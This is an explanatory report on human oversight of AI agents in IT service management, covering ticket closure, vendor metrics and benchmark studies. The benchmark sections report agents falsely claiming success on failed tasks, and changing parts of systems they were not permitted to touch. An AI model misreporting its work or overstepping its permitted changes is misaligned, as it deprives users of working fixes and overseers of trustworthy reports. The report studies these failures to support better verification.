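# Human oversight and accountability for AI agents in IT service management

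## What do AI agents do in IT service management?

IT service management (ITSM) is the set of processes an organisation uses to provide, support and change its IT services, such as email, laptops, network access, payroll software and the servers behind a public website. Organisations have begun to give part of this work to AI agents, programs that can reset a password, install an application or restart a server without a person carrying out each step. People are still accountable for what these agents do, so an organisation that uses them has to decide who watches them, how it will know that a repair worked, and who is responsible when an agent causes damage.

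### The service desk and its records

Most of the work arrives through the service desk, which employees contact first when they need technical help. An employee reports a fault or makes a request by chat, email, phone or web portal, and the desk opens a ticket. The ticket records who asked, what they need, how urgent it is, what anyone has done about it and its current status. Changing the status to closed ends work on the ticket, whether or not the user's problem is solved.

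ITSM practice sorts work into four kinds: incidents, problems, changes and service requests. An incident is an unplanned interruption of an IT service or a reduction in its quality, such as an outage that stops staff from reading their email. A problem is the cause of one or more incidents. If faulty storage hardware caused the email outage, it can cause another even after email is working again. Replacing that hardware is a change, which covers adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect an IT service. A service request is a user's request for something routine, such as a new employee's request for a mailbox.

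Labelling work as an incident, an access request or a change matters because each follows different rules. Incidents need a fast response. Access requests need someone to decide whether the person is entitled to access, and changes usually need a review because careless changes are a common cause of incidents. An agent can do work in more than one category within a minute. If it fixes a login fault by altering the user's permissions, it has handled an incident by making a change, and may also have granted an access request.

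Support staff work in tiers. First-line staff take each ticket first and handle the routine cases, second-line staff know particular systems in more depth, and third-line staff are often the engineers who build or maintain those systems. Escalation means handing a ticket from one team to another, or from an AI agent to a person. Service-level targets set time limits, such as replying to an urgent incident within fifteen minutes and restoring service within four hours. The performance measures in IBM's guide *AI service desk* are resolution time and adherence to such targets. Both mainly reward speed, which is what software does best.

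Alongside tickets, IT teams keep a configuration management database (CMDB), an inventory of devices, applications and services that records the dependencies between them. A technician consults it before restarting a server to find out what else will stop. An agent needs it for the same reason, but an out-of-date record is a bigger problem for the agent, because an experienced technician may remember that the payroll system moved last month. TechTarget's *ServiceNow touts AI governance for its Autonomous Workforce* quotes Keith Kirkpatrick, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, who makes a similar point about support documentation. Agents depend on it, he says, but many enterprises have never finished cleaning theirs up.

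### Chatbots, scripts and agents

As recently as 2021, according to ITPro's *Helping the helpdesk*, users typically submitted a ticket, and someone in IT eventually picked it up and fixed the problem. For many businesses, the first use of AI in this process was a basic chatbot. Scripts were already doing some of the repetitive work.

A chatbot replies with text, so when a user asks about a forgotten password, it finds the relevant instructions and leaves the user to follow them. A script can carry out the reset, but it only follows the steps a programmer set in advance. It verifies the user, generates a temporary password and sends it. If the actual problem is an expired security certificate, the script still resets the password, and the user remains unable to log in.

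In this report, an AI agent is a system in which a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language) chooses an action, carries it out through tools connected to other systems, and reads the result before choosing the next action. This loop continues until the task appears complete or the agent escalates it. Because the agent chooses each step based on earlier results, it can find nothing wrong with the password and go on to check the certificate without being told to.

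The line between agents and scripts is less clear in actual products. Techzine's *ServiceNow replaces people with AI specialists using Autonomous Workforce* presents ServiceNow's agent as new because it works without scripts, and says it has access to systems as an employee would. A spokesperson for ServiceNow, a US company that sells one of the main ITSM platforms, instead stressed to TechTarget that the agent runs inside a system that has managed approvals and compliance for two decades. The two accounts are compatible if the model picks the steps and conventional, rule-based workflows execute many of them. The model's freedom then depends on how the customer sets up the product, so buyers cannot judge it from the label "agent" alone.

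### One VPN ticket, step by step

Vendors often demonstrate their agents on a broken VPN (virtual private network), the encrypted connection through which people outside the office reach internal systems. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow debuts Autonomous Workforce, EmployeeWorks automation tools* (2026) reported that ServiceNow used such a case at its February 2026 launch. ServiceNow did so again in October for a different product. An employee working from home might, for example, write in the company chat that she cannot connect.

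When an employee reports that she can't connect to the VPN, the agent opens a ticket and classifies it. If the VPN worked for her yesterday, the ticket is an incident. If she has never had remote access, it is a service request, and somebody must decide whether to grant it.

The next step is to check her identity. A chat login under her name is enough proof for sending instructions, but not for a password reset or new permissions, because a thief who had taken over the account would ask for the same things. Before making either change, the agent can require confirmation on the phone she registered with the company.

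To diagnose why an employee can't connect to the VPN, the agent queries other systems. It first checks whether her colleagues are connected. If none of them are, the fault lies with the service, and her ticket should be linked to an outage that engineers may already be repairing. The agent also checks whether her account is locked, her password has expired, or her VPN software is too old, and whether the company directory, the central list of accounts and their permissions, still places her in the group that may use the VPN. Suppose she was removed from that group last night, when the personnel system recorded her move to another department. The removal may be an unintended side effect of the transfer, or it may be correct because her new post doesn't include remote access. She can't connect in either case, but her access should be restored only if the removal was a mistake, so the agent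 should ask her manager.

Once the manager agrees, the agent adds her to the group. Agents commonly take this sort of action either by operating web pages as a person would or by sending commands directly to an application programming interface (API), the set of commands that a program accepts from other programs. In *We built an AI agent for ServiceNow*, King and Mendis (2026) report that their company's agent first worked through a web browser. They later switched it to an API, using the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting language models to other software. They report that tasks then finished faster.

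The directory then returns a message that the command succeeded, which confirms only that she is in the group. A successful connection in the VPN log after the change would be better evidence that her access is back, as would confirmation from her. ServiceNow's October demonstration included such a check. *ServiceNow launches conversational interface to its service desk* (Gillin, 2026) describes an automation that sends VPN guidance, checks whether access is back, determines whether approval is needed and asks a manager for it.

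Finally, the agent updates the ticket with the cause, the command, the account used to run it, the manager's approval and the result of the check, and changes the ticket's status. It may also add what it found to the knowledge base, the store of articles that staff and agents consult. If the connection had still failed, the agent would have passed the ticket to second-line support with the same notes, so the employee wouldn't have to explain everything again.

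### Four levels of authority

The agent in this example had more freedom at some steps than at others. It is useful to separate four levels of authority.

| Level | What the agent may do | Service-desk example | Server-repair example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Explain or recommend, while a person does everything else | Sends an employee the steps for setting up VPN software | Reads an alert and suggests which team should take it |
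| Read-only investigation | Query live systems but alter nothing | Looks up whether an account is locked, and since when | Searches error records and recent changes for the likely cause of a slowdown |
| Supervised change | Change a system after a person approves each action | Adds an employee to the VPN group once her manager agrees | Returns a service to its previous software version once the engineer on duty agrees |
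| Bounded autonomous change | Act alone within set limits | Unlocks ordinary staff accounts, but never an administrator's | Restarts one failed process, at most twice an hour, then escalates |

These levels apply to individual actions, so one product can operate at several of them. The agent on the VPN ticket investigated with read-only access and then made a supervised change. If a policy had let it restore any group membership lost in the past day, the same command, run by the same technology, would have been a bounded autonomous change. Describing an agent as "autonomous" is therefore of little use without specifying for which actions, on whose accounts and up to what limit.

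Server repair was slow to reach the upper levels of automation. The field is called AIOps (artificial intelligence for IT operations), a term the research firm Gartner introduced in 2016. It uses the data that running systems record about themselves: metrics such as processor load, logs of individual events, and traces that follow one user request through the services that help answer it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 research papers from 2020 to 2024 and observe that earlier deep-learning work on automatic repair mostly stopped at sorting incidents or recommending a solution. They describe the models of that period as specific to particular systems and tasks, so a small change to the software could spoil a model's performance, and diagnosing one failure might take several models. They expect language models to carry automation further because these can read unstructured logs,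 write scripts and call tools.

Commercial products now range from agents that report on incidents to agents that trigger repairs. ServiceNow (2026) announced both kinds in May. Its agent for site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services running) sorts incidents and writes the report afterwards, which requires little power to change anything. Its AIOps agent detects anomalies and triggers the repair. The company keeps people involved in investigating and containing security incidents.

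### Products in use in late 2026

ServiceNow's first-line agent is the best-documented case. The company announced it in February 2026 to handle password resets and account unlocks, software installation, network faults and VPN access. Early testers included the city of Raleigh, North Carolina, and the pharmacy and insurance group CVS Health. On 5 May, ServiceNow announced that the agent was available. 金融界's *ServiceNow(NOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), an AI-assisted Chinese translation of the company's earnings call, reports that by late October the agent was running autonomously at customers of different sizes and in different industries, and that more than 100 customers were using the company's wider family of AI "specialists".

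The performance figures come from ServiceNow, which sells the agents. It claims that they handle over 90% of its own employees' IT requests, and that the first-line agent resolves cases 99% faster than staff do. In the May release, the second figure applies to the cases assigned to the agent. If the agent receives the simple tickets and people receive the rest, the agent will look much faster even if it would have no advantage on the same ticket. "Handle" is also vague, and Techzine asked in February how many requests the agent had forwarded to second- and third-line staff. In October the chief executive, Bill McDermott, put the speed advantage at 85%. If both percentages are cuts in elapsed time, a 100-minute job would take one minute at 99% and fifteen at 85%. In his prepared remarks, McDermott did not explain the difference or say how many tickets failed, were reopened or went on to a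 person.

Customers' reports offer less evidence than they seem to. Raleigh's chief information officer cites a 98% "deflection rate" for a virtual agent named Ral-E, but credits the AI specialists only with saving the equivalent of a month of working time. Deflection counts requests that did not reach support staff, whether or not users got what they needed, so Techzine's *ServiceNow expands autonomous workforce to nearly all business roles* (2026) went too far in reporting the 98% as tickets resolved. The software company Docusign describes handling 90% of tickets autonomously as a goal. The industrial group Honeywell says that its assistant, "Red", eliminated most service-desk conversations, which also describes contact with staff. An Asian telecommunications company with more than 130,000 employees and contractors plans to put 70,000 IT requests a year through ServiceNow's agents, so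 its results are not yet known.

Even the availability of server-repair agents is uncertain. In May Techzine reported that the IT operations agents would arrive in June. In October ServiceNow said it expected the AIOps agent to be generally available in the fourth quarter, but also claimed that the agent had cut median resolution time by 40% in its first month. Presumably some customers had early access. The company had also listed its customer-relations agents as available in May, then promised their general release for the fourth quarter, so announcements in this market are a poor guide to what buyers can use.

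ServiceNow's newer product, Flow, launched on 1 October for organisations that do not want a full ITSM installation. Employees ask for help in Slack or Microsoft Teams, and Flow answers from company documents, completes routine requests such as password resets, or passes requests to a person. Gillin reports that after a support worker has solved an issue, an IT manager can turn the solution into an automated workflow with a single click, and later requests of that kind need no developer. This matters for oversight because a fix that suited one employee can become the standard response to all similar requests.

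Salesforce, a competitor best known for sales software, offers Agentforce IT Service, a support suite built around conversation with an AI agent. The "Digital Worker" that King and Mendis describe instead takes over the maintenance of ServiceNow and other business applications, work that administrators do and ordinary users never see.

It is hard to establish how widely organisations rely on such agents. TechTarget wrote in February that fully autonomous automation rarely reached production. ServiceNow (2026) reported in its October quarterly results that customers' use of its agentic AI in production was more than thirteen times the previous year's level, but it gave no starting figure, and the number covers every business function. Salesforce and ITPro both cite a Gartner forecast that agents will resolve 80% of common customer service issues on their own by 2029, but this forecast is about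 customer service, not employees' IT tickets. In May, Fortune (2026) expected the year to make clearer whether ServiceNow's agents deliver at the promised scale. Published figures indicate that adoption has grown, but the quality of the agents' repairs remains largely undocumented.

### Why the work is hard to oversee

The most obvious difficulty is volume. The telecommunications company's 70,000 requests a year come to about 190 a day. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, checking them would take more than 5,800 hours a year, or the working time of three or four people. That would use up much of the saving that justified the agent. *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes Paul Fipps, ServiceNow's president of global customer operations, as saying that some clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. His company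 sells software that does the checking, so he is not neutral, but the figures above support his point where the alternative is a person reading every ticket.

The agents also hold privileged access, which gives them permissions that ordinary employees lack. An agent that can reset any password can in effect enter any account, and one that can edit the directory can control who reads the payroll files. First-line technicians have always had some of this power. ServiceNow limits its agents' permissions to their role and records their actions, and Techzine says the same controls apply to human colleagues. But an agent can do more damage than a technician with the same permissions. A technician who misunderstands VPN groups will mishandle a few tickets before a colleague notices, while an agent can repeat the error on every matching ticket that day. In server repair, one command may affect all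 the users of a service at once.

The person best placed to complain often has no reason to. The employee in the VPN example knows she can connect, but she can't see the directory, so she can't tell whether the agent put her back in her old group or in a broader one that also gives her access to the finance department's files. Her thanks in the chat are decent evidence that the connection problem is fixed, but no evidence of what permissions she now has.

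## Does a closed ticket mean that the problem was solved?

A closed ticket shows only that work on it has ended. Many users say nothing after a repair, and their tickets close anyway. The employee who thanked the agent for fixing her VPN gave better evidence that the problem was solved than many tickets contain, but a monthly report can count her ticket and theirs the same way.

### How a ticket comes to be closed

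Most ticketing systems use some version of three states: in progress, resolved and closed. A ticket is in progress while a person or an agent works on it. It becomes resolved when whoever did the work believes the fix is in place, and closed when nobody expects to do anything more. If the user then reports that the fault is still there, the ticket goes back to in progress and the system records a reopening.

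The status "resolved" is a claim by the party that made the repair, and the user can dispute it before the ticket is closed. ISO/IEC 20000-1, the international standard for IT service management, requires organisations to record, classify, prioritise, resolve and close incidents, and to escalate them where necessary, but it leaves any waiting period before closure to each organisation. ITIL, a widely used body of guidance, also lets organisations define their own statuses. Its 2011 edition advised the service desk to check that the user was satisfied and agreed to closure. It also accepted automatic closure after a period without contact, such as two working days, if the organisation had agreed the rule with its users beforehand.

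When the agent marks a ticket resolved, the system prompts the user to reply if the problem persists, and closes the ticket automatically if no reply arrives before a timer runs out. Without the timer, the desk would carry thousands of finished tickets, because people rarely write back to confirm that a fix worked. But a user who doesn't reply may also be on leave, have borrowed a colleague's laptop, or have given up. Suppose an agent restores someone's remote access on a Friday afternoon, and she next works from home the following Thursday. If the timer is set to two working days, her ticket closes on Tuesday, before she has tried the connection.

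The right person to confirm that a problem was solved depends on what needs to be checked. The user knows whether she can work again. Her manager, or the owner of the application, knows whether her new permissions are right. For a service with thousands of users, the engineers who run it need data on all of them, since one satisfied user is weak evidence about the rest. An agent can make these roles less distinct, because the same software may make the change, judge the result and set the ticket's status.

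### Five outcomes behind one word

Reports on service desks often use "resolved" for five different outcomes.

| Outcome | Example ticket | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Deflection | An employee asks for VPN access and a chatbot sends him an article, so the request never reaches support staff | He still has no access |
| Closure | An agent resets a password and closes the ticket, and the employee never replies | Nobody knows whether she can log in |
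| User-confirmed resolution | An agent reinstalls a video-call program, and the employee writes that his camera works | The reinstallation may have changed something he can't see |
| Restored service, cause still present | Log files fill a server's disk and email stops, so an agent deletes the files and email works again | The disk will fill again |
| Removal of the cause | An engineer corrects the setting that made the server write too many logs, and disk use stays level for a month | The new setting could still affect something else |

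One ticket can fit both the deflection and closure rows. Moveworks, which sells an AI assistant for employee support, describes a system that answers a request for VPN access with a loosely related article on VPN policy, then marks the ticket resolved without changing the employee's access. The employee reopens it two hours later.

An organisation can properly close an incident while its cause is still present, because the cause belongs in a separate problem record, which may stay open for weeks. If nobody opens that record, the fault may keep recurring. For example, if a disk fills every Monday and an agent clears it within a minute, the service desk will log 52 genuine resolutions a year for a fault that correcting one setting would end. An organisation that looks only at resolution counts would conclude that the agent is doing well.

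### What vendors count as a resolution

Serval, which sells AI-based ITSM software, gives one of the clearer formulas for automation rate on its page *Zero-touch ticket resolution*. It divides the number of tickets completed with no human intervention by all completed tickets in scope. Serval excludes portal clicks and redirected chats, and it uses a separate "AI-assisted" category for tickets that a person closed after an automated workflow ran. A manager's approval doesn't count as human intervention, because the IT staff did no work.

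This is a strict measure of saved labour, but it ignores whether the user confirmed the fix, so a ticket on which she stayed silent counts the same as one she confirmed. It also excludes tickets that are still open and anything out of scope, and Serval advises customers to leave unfamiliar incidents, policy exceptions and vendor outages until later. In Serval's main customer example, the AI search company Perplexity says it automated more than 50% of incoming requests, rather than completed ones. If an organisation received 1,000 requests, completed 900 and automated 500 of them, it could report 50% on Perplexity's base or 56% on Serval's.

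Moveworks defines closure more strictly than it measures it. It says true closure requires an authorised action, a validated outcome, documentation and a notice to the employee, and elsewhere on the page it adds user confirmation. For a VPN request, that means checking the employee's role and entitlement, granting access and testing the connection. But the "autonomous resolution rate" it recommends counts tickets "closed with little or no manual intervention", a looser standard than Serval's "zero", with no mention of validation. Moveworks puts this rate at about 88–89% for the chipmaker Broadcom but does not say how many of those tickets met its full definition.

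Intercom sells an AI agent for customer support rather than employee IT. Under its 2025 billing terms, it charged 99 cents per resolution and counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped or left without asking for more help. ServiceNow gives no comparable formula for its 90% figure, so a buyer can't tell whether it includes users who left without confirming.

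These percentages measure different things. To compare them, a buyer would have to ask each vendor which tickets are in the denominator, whether the user had to confirm anything, and whether tickets that are later reopened still count.

### An invented example with 1,000 tickets

In an invented example, a service desk receives 1,000 tickets in one month, and its AI agent closes 800 of them. Users confirm the fix on 480 and reopen 40. The other 280 close after a period with no reply from the user. The desk audits a random sample of 100 of these 280 and finds that 15 of the problems are unsolved.

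If all 280 silent closures include 15% that left the problem unsolved, 42 were failures and 238 were real repairs. Adding the 238 to the 480 confirmed fixes gives 718 solved problems.

| Measure | Tickets counted | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Headline closure rate | 800 | 80% |
| Closures minus reopened tickets | 760 | 76% |
| User-confirmed rate | 480 | 48% |
| Estimated true rate | 718 | 71.8% |

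The headline rate is too high, but the confirmed rate is much further from the estimate, because most silent users in this example got what they needed. An organisation that counted only explicit confirmations would leave out 238 successful repairs. The estimate is also uncertain. With a sample of 100, the share of silent closures that were unsolved could plausibly be from 9% to 23%, which puts the overall rate between roughly 70% and 73%. The estimate also assumes that the 480 confirmations are right. If one in twenty of those users was mistaken, the rate drops to 69.4%.

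### What happens when money depends on the count

Suppose this desk pays its vendor one dollar per resolution. If the desk counts a user's silence as a resolution but excludes reopened tickets, it pays $760, including $42 for problems that nobody solved. If it counts only confirmed fixes, it pays $480, and the vendor gets nothing for 238 real repairs. The vendor would probably respond by raising its price or pestering users for confirmation.

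The $42 is small compared with the effect on tickets where the agent could either try a fix or pass the user to a person. On a ticket where the available fix has a 30% chance of working, the vendor earns nothing if the agent escalates. If the agent applies the fix and marks the ticket resolved, the vendor earns a dollar whenever the user stays silent, even if the fix failed and the user gave up. So the vendor earns the most when the agent tries fixes that are unlikely to work and escalates late, while the user would be better off reaching a technician at once.

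This can happen without anyone cheating. A product team that tunes an agent for a higher resolution rate will tend to settle on a shorter timer or a less visible button for reaching a person, because both raise the rate. A service-desk manager whose bonus depends on closing 80% of tickets has a similar incentive. Speed targets make the problem worse, because if the clock stops when the agent marks a ticket resolved, a wrong fix after one minute improves the average resolution time. Moveworks recommends measuring from submission to verified closure, which removes that reward if somebody actually checks that the problem was solved.

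A contract can reduce the incentive by basing the price of silent closures on the share that an audit finds were actually fixed. In the invented example, that is 85 cents each, for a total bill of $718. Each failed fix that the audit finds then lowers the price of every silent closure. The customer should pick the audit sample, since the vendor would gain from choosing tickets that were likely to have been fixed.

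### What reopen rates, repeat contacts and satisfaction scores miss

Both vendors tell buyers to watch for reopened tickets. Moveworks treats a high rate of reopening or repeat contact as a sign of what it calls "automation theater". Serval lists reopenings and user feedback among its quality checks and calls an automation rate without quality "a vanity metric". Neither company includes these checks in its headline formula.

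In the invented example, the reopen rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%. The estimated number of failures is 82 (the 40 reopened tickets plus the 42 unsolved silent ones), or just over 10% of closures, so the reopen rate includes only about half of them. It leaves out people who gave up, found a way round the fault, or filed a new ticket because the old one no longer accepted replies. Rules on reopening tickets can make this last group large. The 2011 ITIL guidance suggested reopening the original ticket if a fault returned within one working day, and otherwise raising a new ticket linked to the old one. Under such a rule, most faults that recur weekly never appear in the reopen rate.

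Counting repeat contacts is meant to catch those new tickets. It needs a matching rule, such as the same person and the same category within seven days, and any rule will misclassify some tickets. An employee might report "VPN down" on Monday and "can't open payroll" on Wednesday because of one missing permission, and the rule would miss the link if the two tickets fall into different categories. It would also miss a colleague's report of the same fault, because the person is different. If the categories are broad, a request for a new mouse two days after a password reset may be counted as a failed repair. Repeat contacts also leave out users who still have the problem but no longer expect help and don't report it again.

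Satisfaction scores come from the people who answer the survey, who are likely to be much the same people who confirm their fixes. The scores are therefore weakest as evidence about the silent tickets, where the doubt is greatest. A survey sent at closure also arrives before the disk has had time to fill again. And, as in the VPN example, users can't rate permissions they never see. Moveworks says that AI can help employee satisfaction reach 90% or more in some cases, but satisfaction could be that high even with a fair number of wrong changes to access rights.

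All three measures depend on the affected person complaining about the right ticket. Suppose an agent gives one employee a software licence by taking it from another who seemed inactive. The first employee is happy, but the second opens a new ticket the next week under her own name, and nothing connects it to the first ticket. Somebody has to check the systems directly to find that sort of harm.

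### When was the November 2026 outage over?

A large outage on 12 November 2026 raised the same question about a whole service. Customers around the world lost access to Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud service for email and calendars, and to features of Teams, SharePoint and Copilot that depend on it. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a latent Windows defect in the gateway servers that Exchange Online uses. The defect was exposed by a combination of reduced capacity during planned maintenance, Teams traffic that had moved onto the same gateways, and peak North American use. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Singapore government's Outlook services fully restored after global Microsoft outage* said that AI agents had nothing to do with the failure.

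Microsoft gave two end times for the outage. It recorded active impact until 16:10 UTC on 13 November, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. It declared the incident resolved about twelve hours later, at 04:15 UTC on 14 November, according to the timeline in El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). In between, engineers monitored the service and the backlog of undelivered email. This resembles the gap between resolving a ticket and closing it, except that Microsoft used the time to check its systems instead of relying on users' silence.

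The outage ended at different times for different customers. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, told CNA that government email had worked since 11 pm local time on 13 November, about an hour before Microsoft's recorded end of impact. The bank UOB had email again that night but warned that replies could be late because its staff still had a backlog of queries. A UOB customer still waiting for an answer could reasonably say that the outage wasn't over.

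Hamilton City Council in New Zealand waited longer. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* reports that the council kept its online counters closed through the weekend, though residents could still pay bills in person. The council then restored the counters one by one after checks, and they were working by the afternoon of Monday 16 November. Microsoft recorded the impact as ending at 5:10 on Saturday morning, New Zealand time, about two days before full online service returned. Life.ru's *Сбой Microsoft парализовал работу госучреждений Новой Зеландии* also reported that the council had switched off online payments, building applications and permits. The account of the checks comes only from Eurasia Review's opinion article, which doesn't describe them or say whether they found anything.

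The article's argument for such checks is still sound. Microsoft can confirm that its servers accept connections, but only the customer can confirm which of its own transactions went through. Eurasia Review gives the hypothetical case of a hospital's purchasing agent that orders supplies just before the connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the acknowledgement never arrives, so the agent's record still shows the order as awaiting confirmation. If the agent tries again when the connection returns, the hospital gets two shipments. An IT agent that orders laptops could make the same mistake if its ticket stayed open after the order had gone through.

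Email could also be working while related problems remained. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes the technology site Neowin on Microsoft's final report. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, but some messages to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for over 30 days expired, and their senders received failure notices. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) therefore overstates the outcome when it says that no email was lost. Neowin also reports delays to a security feature that removes malicious messages after delivery. An administrator could not have detected those delays by sending a test email and seeing it arrive.

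In this outage too, restoring the service was separate from removing the cause. Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365大規模障害、なぜ復旧に時間がかかった？* (2026) reports that Microsoft's notice ended with the status "Service restored" while the company was still investigating the root cause. During the recovery, engineers had brought servers back, but the servers stopped responding again once traffic returned. An agent that closed a ticket as soon as a restarted server responded would have been wrong within minutes. The engineers eventually built an update that returned the faulty code to its earlier state, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. The update fixed the defect but not the weaknesses that had let one server's failure spread to the next. Windows Central lists changes to traffic distribution and smaller failure zones among the work Microsoft still planned.

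According to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, Microsoft introduced the defect in July in a fix for an earlier fault, and rolled the fix out over several weeks without seeing any problems. Its load tests had used older, weaker hardware on which the defect was less likely to show. Whoever closed the ticket for that fix probably had better evidence that it worked than most service desks collect, but the fix ran worldwide for more than three months before it helped to bring down email for a day.

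## How often do agents report a fix that failed or did not last?

Controlled tests are better evidence on this question than ticket records because test designers know what state the system should end in. They can therefore count false successes, in which an agent claims a task is complete but the system's state shows it is not. In the tests so far, false successes make up from 3% to about 75% of the agents' failures, and the settings differ too much for an average to be meaningful.

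### Customer-service agents

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 published runs of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service at an airline, a retailer and a telecommunications company. In each run, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight, and the agent talks to the customer and uses tools to act on the request. A program then compares the final records with those a correct solution would produce. The eight models tested, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, predate the current generation.

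The agents succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730. Advani used phrase-matching software to sort the failures by the agent's last message. A failure counted as a false success if the message claimed a completed action, such as a processed refund, and as an honest failure if the agent admitted that it could not do the task or passed the customer to a person. About a fifth of the failures did not clearly fit either category. In a check of 200 failures, the software's labels matched human judgment 91.5% of the time.

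| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, as a share of failures | False successes, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

People are likely to quote the share of failures that agents reported as successes, and that figure is easy to misread. An agent that failed once in a thousand tasks and reported that one as a success would score 100%. A service desk needs to know how often a claim of success is wrong. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, the agents claimed success 8,762 times and were wrong 616 times, or 7%.

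The share of failures that were false successes varied widely between models. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which was trained to reason at length before acting. Advani read Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning and found that the model tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

Agents made fewer false claims of success in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of things independently. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. Advani suggests, only as a hypothesis, that agents make fewer false claims when somebody else can check, because just one domain allowed this and it produced only 15 false successes. The telecom tasks may also have suited the agents better, since they failed 11% of those runs and 22% of the others.

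Advani's highest figure comes from AppWorld, a test in which agents write code to operate simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Some of these agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry (75.8%), the agent had written "success". Advani left out runs that stopped without an entry and two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. The models were also old, and the best known was GPT-4o.

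In the false claims from AppWorld, the agent typically read a lot of data, changed nothing and reported success. False claims made up 88% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest, so an organisation can't assume that an agent's reports are more reliable on simple tickets.

### Incident-Arena: repairs under live traffic

A server repair is harder to verify than a refund, which can be confirmed by checking the database. The repaired server may answer one request and then stall under load, or it may lose the repair at its next restart. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for these cases.

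Each of its 20 tasks starts a working business application on a small Kubernetes cluster, plants a fault in it and sends it simulated traffic. Kubernetes is software that runs and restarts the parts of an application. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat system modelled on Slack, six use an open-source business administration package, and one uses an online shop. The agent can read performance data and logs, but may change only what the task permits. It has an hour but can declare itself finished sooner.

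Two sets of checks, which Fu and colleagues call gates, then decide whether the repair counts:

- The outcome gate sends fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent has stopped. It measures how many requests succeed, how fast the replies are and how many errors occur, and compares the results with those of the healthy system.
- The safety gate restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, to find out whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent stayed within its permitted changes and left protected data intact.

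A repair has to pass both gates because either one alone would be too lenient. For example, an agent can relieve an overloaded queue by deleting its jobs, which returns response times to normal but loses everybody's work. Of the 3,000 trials, 1,236 passed one gate and failed the other. No language model takes part in the grading, and for every task the researchers confirmed that a scripted reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

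Fu and colleagues ran ten models at every available reasoning setting, three times on each task. Overall, 38% of the trials passed. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, passed about 64% of its trials, although the paper elsewhere gives 60% and 65%. Averaged across reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 54%, and the two weakest models 26%. Among the eight models with five settings, the pass rate rose from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error, while the cost per trial more than doubled.

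The paper then classifies 1,948 failures:

| What went wrong | Failures | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| The planted fault, or damage from it, was still there | 809 | Duplicate records remain in the database |
| The repair did not last | 782 | The change disappears when the service restarts |
| The agent declared itself finished too early | 756 | The service is still too slow under traffic |
| The agent changed something not permitted | 448 | It alters a part of the system unrelated to the fault |
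| The agent never declared itself finished | 317 | The hour runs out |

The rows add up to far more than 1,948 because one run can belong in several of them. For example, an agent that makes a temporary change and stops before the service has recovered has both declared the work finished too early and made a repair that won't last. The counts are best treated as approximate, since the table of gate results implies 1,861 failures. The agent had declared the work finished in more than 80% of the failures. That isn't quite a false success rate, because the ordinary tasks did not require the agent to state that the fault was gone.

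### Why the correct fix often wasn't enough

The agents were good at finding the right repair. They took the first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. Of the 2,967 runs with a usable record, 1,638 contained every action in the reference repair, but only 966 of those (59%) passed.

About half of the other 672 failed only at the outcome gate. In some, the fix hadn't taken effect when the agent stopped, because a queue was still draining or a restart was in progress. More often, the agent had corrected the setting but hadn't dealt with the backlog or inconsistent records left by the fault, which kept the service outside its normal range until somebody cleared them.

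Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent spoiled its own repair. In 145 runs, it moved a maintenance job from one unsafe time to another. In 38, it set the database connection limit correctly, then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Agents that declared themselves finished within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19%, even though declaring too early was among the most common failures. Fu and colleagues attribute this gap to the changes agents make while they wait. Runs with no further changes after the full fix passed 70% of the time, against 53% for runs with more changes. Quick finishers also did better within the same task, so task difficulty doesn't explain the gap. But an agent may also wait because it can see that its repair isn't working, and then the delay is a symptom of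 the failure. Fu and colleagues' advice to test the repair under load and then leave it alone is sensible under either explanation.

Partial repairs are probably the closest match to everyday service-desk mistakes. Twelve of the tasks contained more than one fault, and in 595 runs on these tasks the agent carried out only part of the reference repair. It declared the repair complete in 549 of these runs, and 15 passed. In most of them, the agent seems to have fixed a fault it found and assumed the job was done.

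A small side experiment shows how an agent can check its work and still be wrong. The researchers changed one task so that an outside process, which the agent couldn't reach, brought the database fault back about once a second. No repair could last, and the agent had to report whether the fault was resolved. It reported success in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, it had tested the database with a write that succeeded just before the fault returned. In all 17 runs of the unmodified task, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly. The false reports were honest mistakes, at least in the sense that the agent had evidence for them. The outcome gate rejected all 11.

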